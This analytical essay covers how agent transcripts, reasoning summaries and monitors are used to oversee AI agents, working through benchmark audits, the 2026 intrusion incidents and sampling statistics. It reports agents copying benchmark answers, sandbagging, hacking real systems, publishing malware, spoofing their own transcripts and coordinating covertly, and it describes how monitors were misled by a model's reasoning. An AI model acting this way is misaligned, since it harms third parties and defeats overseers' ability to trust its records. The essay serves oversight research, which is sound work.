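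Reading the log while the agents are still working is harder because the plan and the information they use keep changing. Users may also need to stop an error before it affects later steps. Passi and Singh therefore recommend that interfaces show a few cues chosen to help users notice a serious problem in time to act. An expert doing important work might see detailed records of each tool the agent used, while a beginner might get alerts and simpler summaries.

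In another task at the biology laboratory, the agent had to decide when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher had a useful cue for checking the result, a graph of the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines on the graph did not, he could quickly see that the analysis had gone wrong somewhere, without reading any code.

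But cues can miss other errors in the same task. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between these programming languages without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one video frame. The graph still looks right, but each label refers to the wrong moment. Cues work for the kinds of failure their designer anticipated, and someone who sees only the cues has no sign of the others.

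The source of the cue also matters. The ticks in the third Microsoft study repeated the agent's own account, so they falsely reassured users when that account was wrong. Software could instead compare the account with the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claim about a result, such as a statement that all tests passed, if the log contains no action that could have verified it. For the aquarium question, it would be useful to alert the user that the agent had not found a youth price and had estimated one. Participants in the second study asked for this kind of information, and one preferred the specification because it showed what the agent could not find.

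Limited attention is a convincing reason to show users selected cues, but none of these studies showed that cues help people catch more errors. The new interface in the third study gave users an overview with links to the details, much as Passi and Singh recommend, and error detection did not improve. A sensible design would show the cues first and keep the full record available, so that a user who becomes suspicious for some other reason can still investigate.

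Users can also reduce what they need to check by limiting the agent before it starts. If an agent has no permission to delete files, for example, nobody has to search its trace for deletions. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set controls in advance and worked on plans with their agents, as well as reviewing the finished work.

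### Reasoning summaries

Many models write a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before an action or answer. This text could contain what a user needs, such as a remark that the youth price isn't on the website and the model will have to guess. But developers of commercial models often show users a *reasoning summary* instead, a shorter text usually written by another model.

AI companies withhold their models' full reasoning mainly for commercial reasons, according to Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. A competitor could train its own model on the full reasoning, and that model would learn more than it would from answers alone because it could imitate each step towards a solution. The reasoning may also contain private data, or dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer.

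Developers could train models to keep such material out of their reasoning, but Panfilov and colleagues note that this could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Hiding the reasoning from the public lets a developer leave it unchanged and still check it for signs of misconduct. This is a fair argument, though it favors the developer's own monitoring at the user's expense. It also doesn't justify withholding the text from an outside reviewer who has agreed to keep it confidential and may already be working from the agent's full transcript. These explanations come from outside researchers, and the developers may weigh their reasons differently.

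Panfilov and colleagues found that the hidden reasoning was more detailed than the summaries, but little is known about what the summaries omit. A short summary can be adequate if it drops only repetition and abandoned ideas, though an abandoned idea is sometimes the important part, for instance if the agent looked for a price, failed to find one and moved on.

The reasoning summaries were often empty in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of how OpenAI models assess human-rights cases. The researchers scored only the models' final assessments because they considered the summaries too compressed and possibly unfaithful.

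The model could have reasoned even when the summary was empty. OpenAI charges for hidden reasoning by length, so the researchers could see from the usage figures how much the model had done. A user could also compare the summary with those figures and would at least know that something was missing. But a user would get no such warning from a fluent summary that leaves out one sentence about a guessed price. Even the full chain of thought might not mention the guess. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that leave out how they reached an answer. A user who doubts the price would do better to look it up on the aquarium's website.

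## Searching agent transcripts with other models: benchmark audits and the 2026 intrusions

A user can look up a single doubtful price, but organisations that develop or test agents run them thousands or millions of times and can't check every result this way. Each run produces a *transcript*, the full record of its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and tool results. People can't read so many long transcripts, so other AI models now search them and pick out a few for people to see.

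### What a pass-or-fail score hides

Testers usually measure an agent on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks, and publish the share it completed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that this score can mislead badly because it reflects the result of each run but not how the agent reached it.

Several of their examples come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents on benchmarks and records what they do. Some web-browsing agents that were supposed to answer questions by researching online instead found a copy of the benchmark, noted in their reasoning what it was, and copied the answers. In another case, agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, a mistake that counts the same as a harmless one in a pass rate.

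Scores can also be too low. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, raised performance on a hacking benchmark by 10% just by installing software packages missing from the agent's environment.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used transcripts to find out why agents fail. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 runs in which agents built on nine models each attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30% of their messages they said, in effect, that the task was unsolvable with the information provided. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required them to use one in every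 turn.

Whether to count a refusal as a failure depends on what the score is for. Suppose the agent that refused 10% of the time passed 45% of all its runs, which is half of the runs in which it didn't refuse. The 45% figure is the relevant one for a company that wants to use the agent as it is. A figure closer to 50% better estimates what the agent could do for a hacker who had found a way around its refusals, unless the refused tasks were unusually easy or hard.

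### An audit of an airline benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative and another model plays the customer. The agent must follow a policy document while it looks up and changes bookings in a database. Software compares its actions with an answer key.

The score estimates how often an agent would complete a task correctly five times out of five. For a task with *n* attempts and *c* successes, the estimate is C(*c*, 5) / C(*n*, 5), the share of possible groups of five attempts in which every attempt succeeded. An agent that succeeds in nine of ten attempts scores 126/252, or 0.5, on that task. The benchmark's score is the average across tasks.

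The audit found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's written policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When Kirgis and colleagues removed all 25 tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply a score of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which were therefore almost impossible to pass reliably.

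The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, but the audit's design meant it could only raise the score. The audit began with tasks that almost no agent had passed and checked only failed runs for faults, so it would have missed any fault that let wrong answers pass.

The transcripts also showed a difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo that a corrected score would still have hidden. The two models had similar overall scores, but in 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy, and GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

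### Searching with a written rubric

A model that searches transcripts needs to know what to look for. "Did the agent cheat?" is too vague, because two readers could reasonably disagree about whether a shortcut counts. Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading some examples first, then writing a *rubric*, a procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows a particular behaviour. In the airline audit, the searching model received the transcript, the policy and the answer key, and followed these steps:

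1. If the run did not fail, stop.
2. If the agent clearly broke the written policy, stop.
3. If the agent ignored what the customer had plainly asked for, stop.
4. Look for a fault in the task, such as an answer key that conflicts with the policy.
5. Flag the task only if such a fault is the best explanation for the failure, and cite the evidence.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied this rubric, and the researchers then checked all 50 tasks by hand. The table also includes the results of a separate audit of the same benchmark, which a team at Amazon did by hand.

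| Searcher | Tasks flagged | Faulty tasks found | False alarms | Faulty tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 1 |
| Amazon's team | 24 | 20 | 4 | 5 |

The models missed very few faulty tasks but raised many false alarms. These counts assume the researchers judged every task correctly, which is debatable because they and Amazon's team agreed on only 41 of the 50. Claude flagged every task that Amazon's team judged faulty, including four of the nine counted as its false alarms. The counts may also overstate how well the models found faults, because the researchers checked the tasks manually after getting the first automated results and may have been influenced by them.

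### Why checking the flagged items does not reveal the misses

The researchers could count the misses only because they checked every task. If they had checked just the 35 that GPT-5 flagged, they would have found the same 12 false alarms but not the two faulty tasks among the other 15.

Let *T* be the number of real problems a search flags, *F* the number of false alarms and *M* the number of real problems it misses. The share of flags that are wrong is *F* / (*T* + *F*). The *miss rate*, the share of real problems the search misses, is *M* / (*T* + *M*). Checking the flagged items gives *T* and *F* but not *M*, so it can't establish the miss rate.

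Suppose a search of a million transcripts flags 100, and people confirm that 90 of them show real misconduct. The search missed 10% of the misconduct cases if the other transcripts contain ten more, and 90% if they contain 810 more. The people checking the 100 flagged transcripts would see the same thing either way. To tell the difference, somebody has to read transcripts that the search did not flag, for instance a random sample.

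Reviewers can also misjudge the flagged items. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that staff sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. As a result, some of those tasks stayed in use longer.

Whether misses or false alarms matter more depends on the purpose of the search. For rare and serious events, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues recommend focusing on avoiding misses, because people can quickly rule out false alarms.

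### Anthropic's search for intrusions

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar during hacking tests, in which a model had to find a piece of secret text on a fictional organisation's computers.

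Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which the company thought a model could have reached the internet. The review found three intrusions into real organisations, involving six runs. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in a testing partner's environment had given them access. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by publication had not noticed the intrusions.

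The review had missed a fourth intrusion. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the agent overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside party's system. The model had tried to abandon the exercise eight times, but the command for doing so did not work.

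The failure appears to have been in selecting which runs to review. The overlooked set was probably never among the 141,006 runs, so people could have checked every result of the first review perfectly without finding the January intrusion. Anthropic also had earlier chances to find it, but before July it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to hacking and records from training. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and kept 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. A person who spent one minute on each of these would need about 77 working years, and a run of a thousand actions would take much longer than a minute to review.

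The wider search found the same four intrusions and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test, because a search with only a 50% chance of catching each intrusion would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also similar, since they all came from the same partner's tests, and Anthropic knew about them when it ran the search. A different kind of intrusion might have been harder to find, especially if its transcript was among the 472 million that the first stage set aside.

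Other organisations' clean results have the same limitation. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller account.

### The models' stated beliefs

Even after the right transcripts were found, it was unclear what they showed. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment* (roughly, getting a model to behave as its developers intend). The models' reasoning text seemed to support this account, because it often described the internet as a simulation.

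In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thinks the models were reckless about possible harm and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, but never properly tested this.

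Anthropic's researchers checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had dismissed. They showed each tool result from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

Part of that gap is reasonable. The researchers asked the fresh copies whether each result looked real, but nobody had asked the original model during the run. It had also been told that it had no internet access, and hacking exercises often contain realistic details. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that the internet is simulated, then sees a sign that is twice as likely to appear on the real one. The chance that it is real rises only to about 2%, but ten independent signs of this strength would raise it to 91%. Mythos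 5 took almost 1,900 actions and seems to have explained away each sign separately, without considering how they added up.

The researchers also interrupted the stored run at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package was published. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer would be private (27%, compared with 13%). Small changes in a question's wording changed the answers too, so no single answer is a reliable record of what the model believed.

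### Replaying the runs with changed evidence

*Resampling* tests what a model does rather than what it reports believing. The researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen action, changed one detail, such as a sign that the target was real, and had the model continue from that point many times. Sometimes another Claude model invented the tool results. A grading model counted how often the harmful behaviour occurred, and the researchers compared that rate with the rate for the unedited version.

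Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it raised the possibility that the target was real in about 11% of unedited replays. Adding evidence that the system was real increased this to 88%, but the model continued with the harmful plan about 45% of the time in both cases. If a belief that it was in a simulation had been the main reason for its behaviour, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often.

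When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model therefore took some account of whether the target was real, but it may have treated any remaining doubt as permission to continue.

A reminder of which systems were in scope made the model stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The model's own recent activity seems to have influenced it more than the instruction did.

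Claude Opus 4.7's stated reasoning, by contrast, was a good guide to its behaviour. The model had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Its reasoning acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, so the model wrongly believed it had permission to attack. Adding a record that showed a long-established business only reduced the share of replays in which the model acted against the company from 69% to about 67%. Correcting the assumption about permission had a much larger effect. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

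The third model, an internal research system, had given Anthropic some hope in July because it stopped its attack on its own after recognising a real company. When the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed down within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. The original transcript, though accurate, was a poor guide to what the model would usually do.

Resampling has its own weaknesses. Each replay starts in the middle of a run that has already gone wrong, which may encourage the model to continue. The invented tool results may be unrealistic, and the grading model can make mistakes.

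The researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, one tool produced text suggesting that the environment was real. But these tools can produce made-up explanations, so someone has to check their output too. Anthropic considers this evidence inconclusive and puts more trust in the models' reasoning text and answers to questions.

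The tests give good reason to withdraw the July explanation, but they don't show that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of misleading anyone in its reasoning. Many of its training tasks took place in simulations, so it may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. New simulated tests cannot easily settle the question. In one such test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, always after correctly deciding that at least part of the situation was fake.

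Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can examine it. METR has also agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's August risk report, so it is not an independent check of the incident transcripts.

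### A monitor persuaded by the reasoning

Developers also use models as *monitors*, which look for misconduct while an agent works or soon afterwards. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents to see whether they would have raised an alarm.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later review that reads the chain of thought | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident |
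| Check that can block each action in advance | Blocked 66% | Blocked 55% | Blocked 7% |
| Classifiers for hacking | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |

The later review would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning described the internet as simulated, so the monitor classified the actions as allowed. When the researchers showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50% of the actions, compared with 1% when the reasoning was included. People made a similar mistake when they accepted an agent's wrong answer because its process looked reasonable.

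Removing the reasoning would not always help, however. The same monitor caught the research model's intrusion largely because that model's reasoning described the harm. Without those remarks, the monitor would probably have missed the incident, since it found nothing to flag in the actions and results alone.

A developer could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate whenever either run raised an alarm. This would have caught all three incidents, but three cases cannot show how many false alarms it would produce in ordinary use. False alarms are why Anthropic does not use the hacking classifiers in these tests. The exercise itself involved hacking, so the classifiers flagged many turns before the models had even reached the internet.

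Plenty of evidence shows that chains of thought can be informative. Before copying a benchmark's answers, the web agents in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard wrote that they had found the benchmark. In another example collected by Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly, because doing too well would bring a penalty. From the score alone, this would have looked like a lack of ability.

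Some statements in a model's reasoning also deserve more trust than others. An admission, such as "I have found the answers", is fairly strong evidence because it does nothing to justify the action. An excuse, such as "this is only a simulation", is weaker evidence because a model may produce it to justify continuing, whether or not it is true. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm when it finds an admission, and keep the alarm even if the model also gives an excuse.

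Rewarding agents for reasoning that looks good could make even admissions rarer, just as training can teach agents to hide errors from a log. Anthropic tries not to train on chains of thought for this reason, but found that it had done so by accident in some training runs.

### Altered transcripts in the Hugging Face incident

The transcripts discussed so far accurately recorded the agents' actions, even when the reasoning in them was misleading. In the OpenAI incident, some of the records were false.

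*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, examines about 1,300 transcripts from the incident. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators found that at least 96 of the transcripts, roughly 7%, were spoofed in places, meaning they showed something other than what the agent had done. All the spoofing they saw was small in scale and easy to recognise, and they found no agent that had used it to hide a large part of its work.

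The true share is probably somewhat higher than 7%, because the automated search missed several cases of spoofing that the investigators found in other ways, and more skilful spoofing would have been harder to detect. But the 7% applies only to agents that had used the message board, where techniques for altering transcripts were circulating, so it is not an estimate for agents in general.

The agents altered their records because they expected an automated scorer to check them for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. The episode shows that a transcript can become less reliable when an agent expects somebody to judge it. The agents discussed cheating openly in their reasoning, which they seem to have assumed the scorer would not read.

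The investigators compared the transcripts with a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. By tracing messages back to the agents that sent them, they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, often for technical reasons.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and reporting nonexistent differences between two datasets.

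GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, much as Anthropic's monitor had accepted Mythos 5's account.

One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The model's account did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators then had a second copy of the model review the episode, and its review suggested that the first account might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

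## How the cases compare, and what checking against originals can establish

The second copy of GPT-5.6 Sol could correct the first copy's reading of a transcript, but if the transcript was false, both copies read the same false record. Many second checks in the other cases share this weakness. The table compares the seven cases on this point and four others that affect a reviewer's chance of noticing a bad rendering.

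| Case | Does the original survive? | Can the reviewer reach it? | Has anyone measured the loss? | Can the system under review influence the rendering? | Does a second check use the same rendering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned tissue slides | Yes | Yes, on request | Yes, in large paired studies | No | Usually |
| Scanned and compressed documents | Only if somebody keeps it | While it exists | Errors shown, frequency unknown | No | Often |
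| Horizon branch accounts | The events did not, but fuller logs did | Subpostmasters could not; the Post Office could, at a cost | No overall rate | Yes, by accident, because Horizon wrote its own records | Often |
| AI summaries of interviews and recordings | Usually | Yes, but slowly | For errors in summaries, not for changed decisions | Yes, the model writes the text | Sometimes |
| Human feedback for training AI | Only if developers store the full run | Seldom in the time allowed | In experiments, some of them disputed | Yes, and training can reward it | Usually |
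| Displayed agent traces | Often, as a web page or a file | Yes, by redoing part of the work | In small studies | Yes, the agent writes most of the display | Often |
| Searched transcripts | The actions do not, but transcripts do | Only for a small share | On one small benchmark | Yes, and some agents altered theirs | Often |

The best measurements come from pathology, where the same person can judge both the slide and its scan. The Home Office is in almost as good a position, since it has the interview transcripts and the caseworkers. It could have some caseworkers decide old claims twice, once with a summary and once without, and count how often the decision changed. This would take staff time but no new technology.

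Measurements also go out of date at different speeds. A laboratory's test of its slide scanner stays useful until the laboratory changes the equipment or its settings. A test of how well people catch an agent's errors applies to one model, and developers now replace their models every few months. The new model may make different errors or describe them more persuasively, so testing needs to be most frequent where the system can influence the rendering reviewers see.

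A shared rendering is often the easiest of these weaknesses to fix. Without any additional reviewers, the second pathologist can read the glass slide instead of the scan, and a police supervisor can listen to part of the recording before opening the report.

### Random checks of items that no program flagged

When a program selects what people see, someone also has to look at items it did not select. Checking a random sample of those items, each with the same chance of being chosen, shows how common problems could be among them.

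If a share *p* of the items has a problem, the chance that *n* random checks all turn out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after *n* clean checks, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the problem rate, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean sample would have been less than 5%.

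The first stage of Anthropic's wider search for intrusions left roughly 472 million transcripts unflagged. If someone checked a random 3,000 of these and found nothing wrong, the upper bound on the share with problems would be 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which still allows about 472,000 problem transcripts. The true number could be zero, but the sample could not show that. At half an hour per transcript, the checks would take 1,500 hours, or most of one person's working year.

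Checking more transcripts only slowly raises the chance of including a problem transcript. The next table gives the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of including at least one.

| Problem transcripts among 472 million | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 472,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 million |
| 100 | 14 million |
| 10 | 122 million |
| 1 | 448 million |

If the unflagged transcripts contained four more intrusions, 3,000 random checks would have about a one in 39,000 chance of including any of them. Random checks are therefore close to useless for showing that a rare and severe event never happened. They work well for finding out whether a search is missing something common, such as agents that routinely claim to have run tests.

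Preventing such events is more promising than looking for them afterwards. Anthropic believes that none of the four intrusions would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. An effective block works on every run, including those nobody reads. Checking the block is also much less work than checking the runs, because thousands of runs can share one environment. A developer with 500 environments could test every one for internet access instead of sampling.

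The 3/*n* bound holds only if the checker recognises every problem they see. If the checker recognises only a share *s* of problems, the bound becomes 3/(*ns*). For problems that leave no sign in the transcript, *s* is zero, so clean checks put no upper limit on how common they are.

### Seeded tests and targeted sampling

An organisation can estimate *s* by planting known problems among the real items and counting how many the checkers find. Airports do this with baggage screeners. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then records whether the screener responds.

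Suppose checkers catch 45 of 60 planted problems, or 75%, and find nothing in 3,000 random transcripts. The upper bound on the problem rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.13%, or 629,000 transcripts. The 75% is an estimate, so a careful analyst would allow for a somewhat higher bound. If the checkers had caught all 60, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 5% on their miss rate.

Test cases have to be planted at the beginning of the process. If Anthropic had planted them only among the 9.2 million transcripts that reached Claude in its wider search, it would have learned how well Claude reads transcripts but nothing about what the first stage discards. The first stage looked for signs such as web addresses, so a useful test case would be an intrusion whose transcript contains few such signs.

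Frequent seeds can make checkers look better than they are. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. People who seldom find anything seem to give up sooner. A test in which half the transcripts are seeded would therefore overstate how well the same people do in ordinary work. The study tested people, and a model that reads each transcript separately may not have this problem.

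A seeded test also covers only the problems its designers thought of. Real incidents with names and details changed make better seeds than invented ones, and an outside team may think of problems the developer did not. Even with both, the next serious failure may look unlike all the earlier ones.

Checkers can also concentrate on the items where a problem would be most likely or most harmful. Suppose that 2 million of the 472 million transcripts come from agents that had hacking tools and might have had internet access. If 3,000 random checks within that group are clean, the group contains at most about 2,000 problem transcripts. The same number of clean checks across the whole collection gives a much weaker limit of about 472,000.

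Checking only the runs listed as risky gives no information about the other 470 million, and the list may be wrong. Anthropic's July review was targeted in this way, and the list left out the set of runs that contained the January intrusion. A sensible plan would put most of the checks into the risky group and spread the rest over all the other runs, partly to find out whether the list is accurate.

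### Records captured separately

A random check can still find only what the record contains. If an agent sent files to an outside server but its transcript shows only local tests, a second reader will miss the transfer just as the first did, however carefully they read.

A network log can reveal data transfers that are missing from the transcript. Traffic from a test environment usually leaves through a gateway, a machine that the developer can place outside the agent's reach. The gateway can record the time, destination and size of each connection. If it recorded 200 megabytes leaving during tests that were supposedly local, the log would conflict with the transcript, and someone would have a reason to investigate.

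Gateway logs would also have suited Anthropic's search. Its software inferred internet access from addresses in the transcripts, but a gateway log lists outside connections directly. A log that covered every environment would have shown all the runs with internet access, including the set that the July review missed.

Reviewers with two separate records can also estimate how many cases both have missed. Ecologists use this method to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and see what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose that a search of transcripts finds 40 runs that contacted an outside system, a search of network logs finds 50, and 30 runs appear on both lists. The network search found 30 of the 40 runs on the transcript list, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all such runs, there were about 50 / 0.75 = 67. The two lists contain 60 different runs, so about seven are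 on neither list.

The estimate is reliable only if the two searches fail independently. If both searches tend to miss the same skilful runs, the true number is higher than 67. Independence is hard to guarantee when an agent can write to both records, so the network log should be stored where the agent cannot change it.

Network logs also miss some of what an agent does. Most traffic is encrypted, so the log shows that an agent contacted a website but often not what it did there. An agent that deletes a local file produces no traffic. A reviewer may also match a connection to the wrong action if the clocks disagree. The times in the Credence and Fujitsu records, for example, differed by an hour.

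### When a copy may replace an original

US regulations let medicine manufacturers keep *true copies* of records, such as photocopies or other accurate reproductions, in place of the originals. *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), from Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, defines a true copy more fully. The copy must have the same information as the original, including its context and structure, and somebody must have verified this, either with a dated signature or by using a validated copying process.

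Context, or *metadata*, is the information that gives a value its meaning. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of the number 23, which means nothing without a unit such as milligrams. A laboratory also needs to know who made the measurement, when, and on which instrument.

The FDA distinguishes between *static* records, which are fixed, and *dynamic* records, which a reader can work with. If a laboratory balance prints a weight on a slip of paper, the slip is a static original, and a photocopy can replace it. A chromatograph, which separates the ingredients of a sample, produces a curve with a peak for each one. The size of a peak depends partly on where the analyst draws the baseline under it. A reviewer needs the electronic file to move the baseline and see whether the batch would still have passed. A printout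 shows only the baseline the analyst chose, so it cannot replace the file, even if every number on it is correct.

The same test can be applied to the renderings in the seven cases:

| Rendering | Could it replace the original under this rule? |
|---|---|
| Transcript compressed without loss and checked against the original file | Yes |
| Transcript exported without its tool results | No, content is missing |
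| Paper page scanned with pattern matching | No, nobody can verify the discarded pixels afterwards |
| Tissue slide scanned at one focal level | No, the reader can no longer change the focus |
| Screenshot of a web page | No, the reader cannot scroll or follow links |
| AI summary or displayed trace | No, it was never meant to contain everything |

A rendering that fails this test can still be useful for daily work. For example, pathologists can diagnose from a scan even if it is not good enough to justify destroying the slide. The rule concerns what an organisation may discard, and it requires checking the rendering before discarding the original, while someone can still compare the two.

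Checking a copy against the original file shows only that the two match. If an entry in the original is false, an exact copy will be false too, and a hash-chained log has the same limit. Drug regulators address false entries separately, by requiring staff to record work as they do it and by reviewing the history of changes to important data. Their inspectors also have the legal power to see the originals, which most people who rely on AI records lack.

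### How long to keep originals

Keeping everything would make later checks easier, but transcripts can contain medical questions, passwords and private documents. European data-protection law does not let organisations keep personal data longer than they need it. A large archive is also a target for thieves, and a hacking transcript may contain stolen credentials or a working method of attack.

Storing text is fairly cheap. If each of the 481 million transcripts took up one megabyte and storage cost $20 per terabyte per month, keeping them all would cost just under $10,000 a month. Body camera video takes far more space, so cost is a stronger objection to keeping it.

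Short retention periods have a serious drawback because people often discover problems late. Anthropic found the January intrusion in August. A company that deleted its test transcripts after six months, the minimum that the EU's AI Act will set for the logs of high-risk systems, could have lost the evidence before anyone looked for it. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, US lawmakers criticised Anthropic for an even shorter delay, as the earliest incident then known, from April, went undetected for about three months.

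Deleting most records but keeping a random sample is a possible compromise. Suppose a developer keeps 1% of its transcripts and later invents a better search. If the search finds no problems in the sample, and would have recognised any that were there, the whole collection contained at most about 300 problems. In general, keeping a share *f* gives an upper bound of about 3/*f* problems, however large the collection was. A sample is much less useful for investigating a particular incident, because there is a 99% chance that the relevant transcript was deleted.

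The balance also differs by type of record. Transcripts from a developer's own tests usually contain little about the public, so the privacy case for deleting them is weak. Customers' conversations are more sensitive, and a developer might keep them only briefly unless a user reports a problem or a monitor raises an alarm. If an interview or recording affects someone's legal rights, the original should be kept for at least as long as the person can challenge the decision, because deleting it earlier would protect their privacy but weaken their appeal.

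### What METR could see and what it could publish

Outsiders who cannot read a company's records may rely on an evaluator who can. METR has reviewed Anthropic's work several times in 2026, and its access has differed greatly between reviews.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. Reviewers working this way can find weak arguments, but they are unlikely to discover an incident that the company left out of its report, because they never see the underlying records.

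Evidence from outside a report can change a reviewer's conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier section on whether Anthropic's models could automate research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarizing a staff survey, and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

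METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

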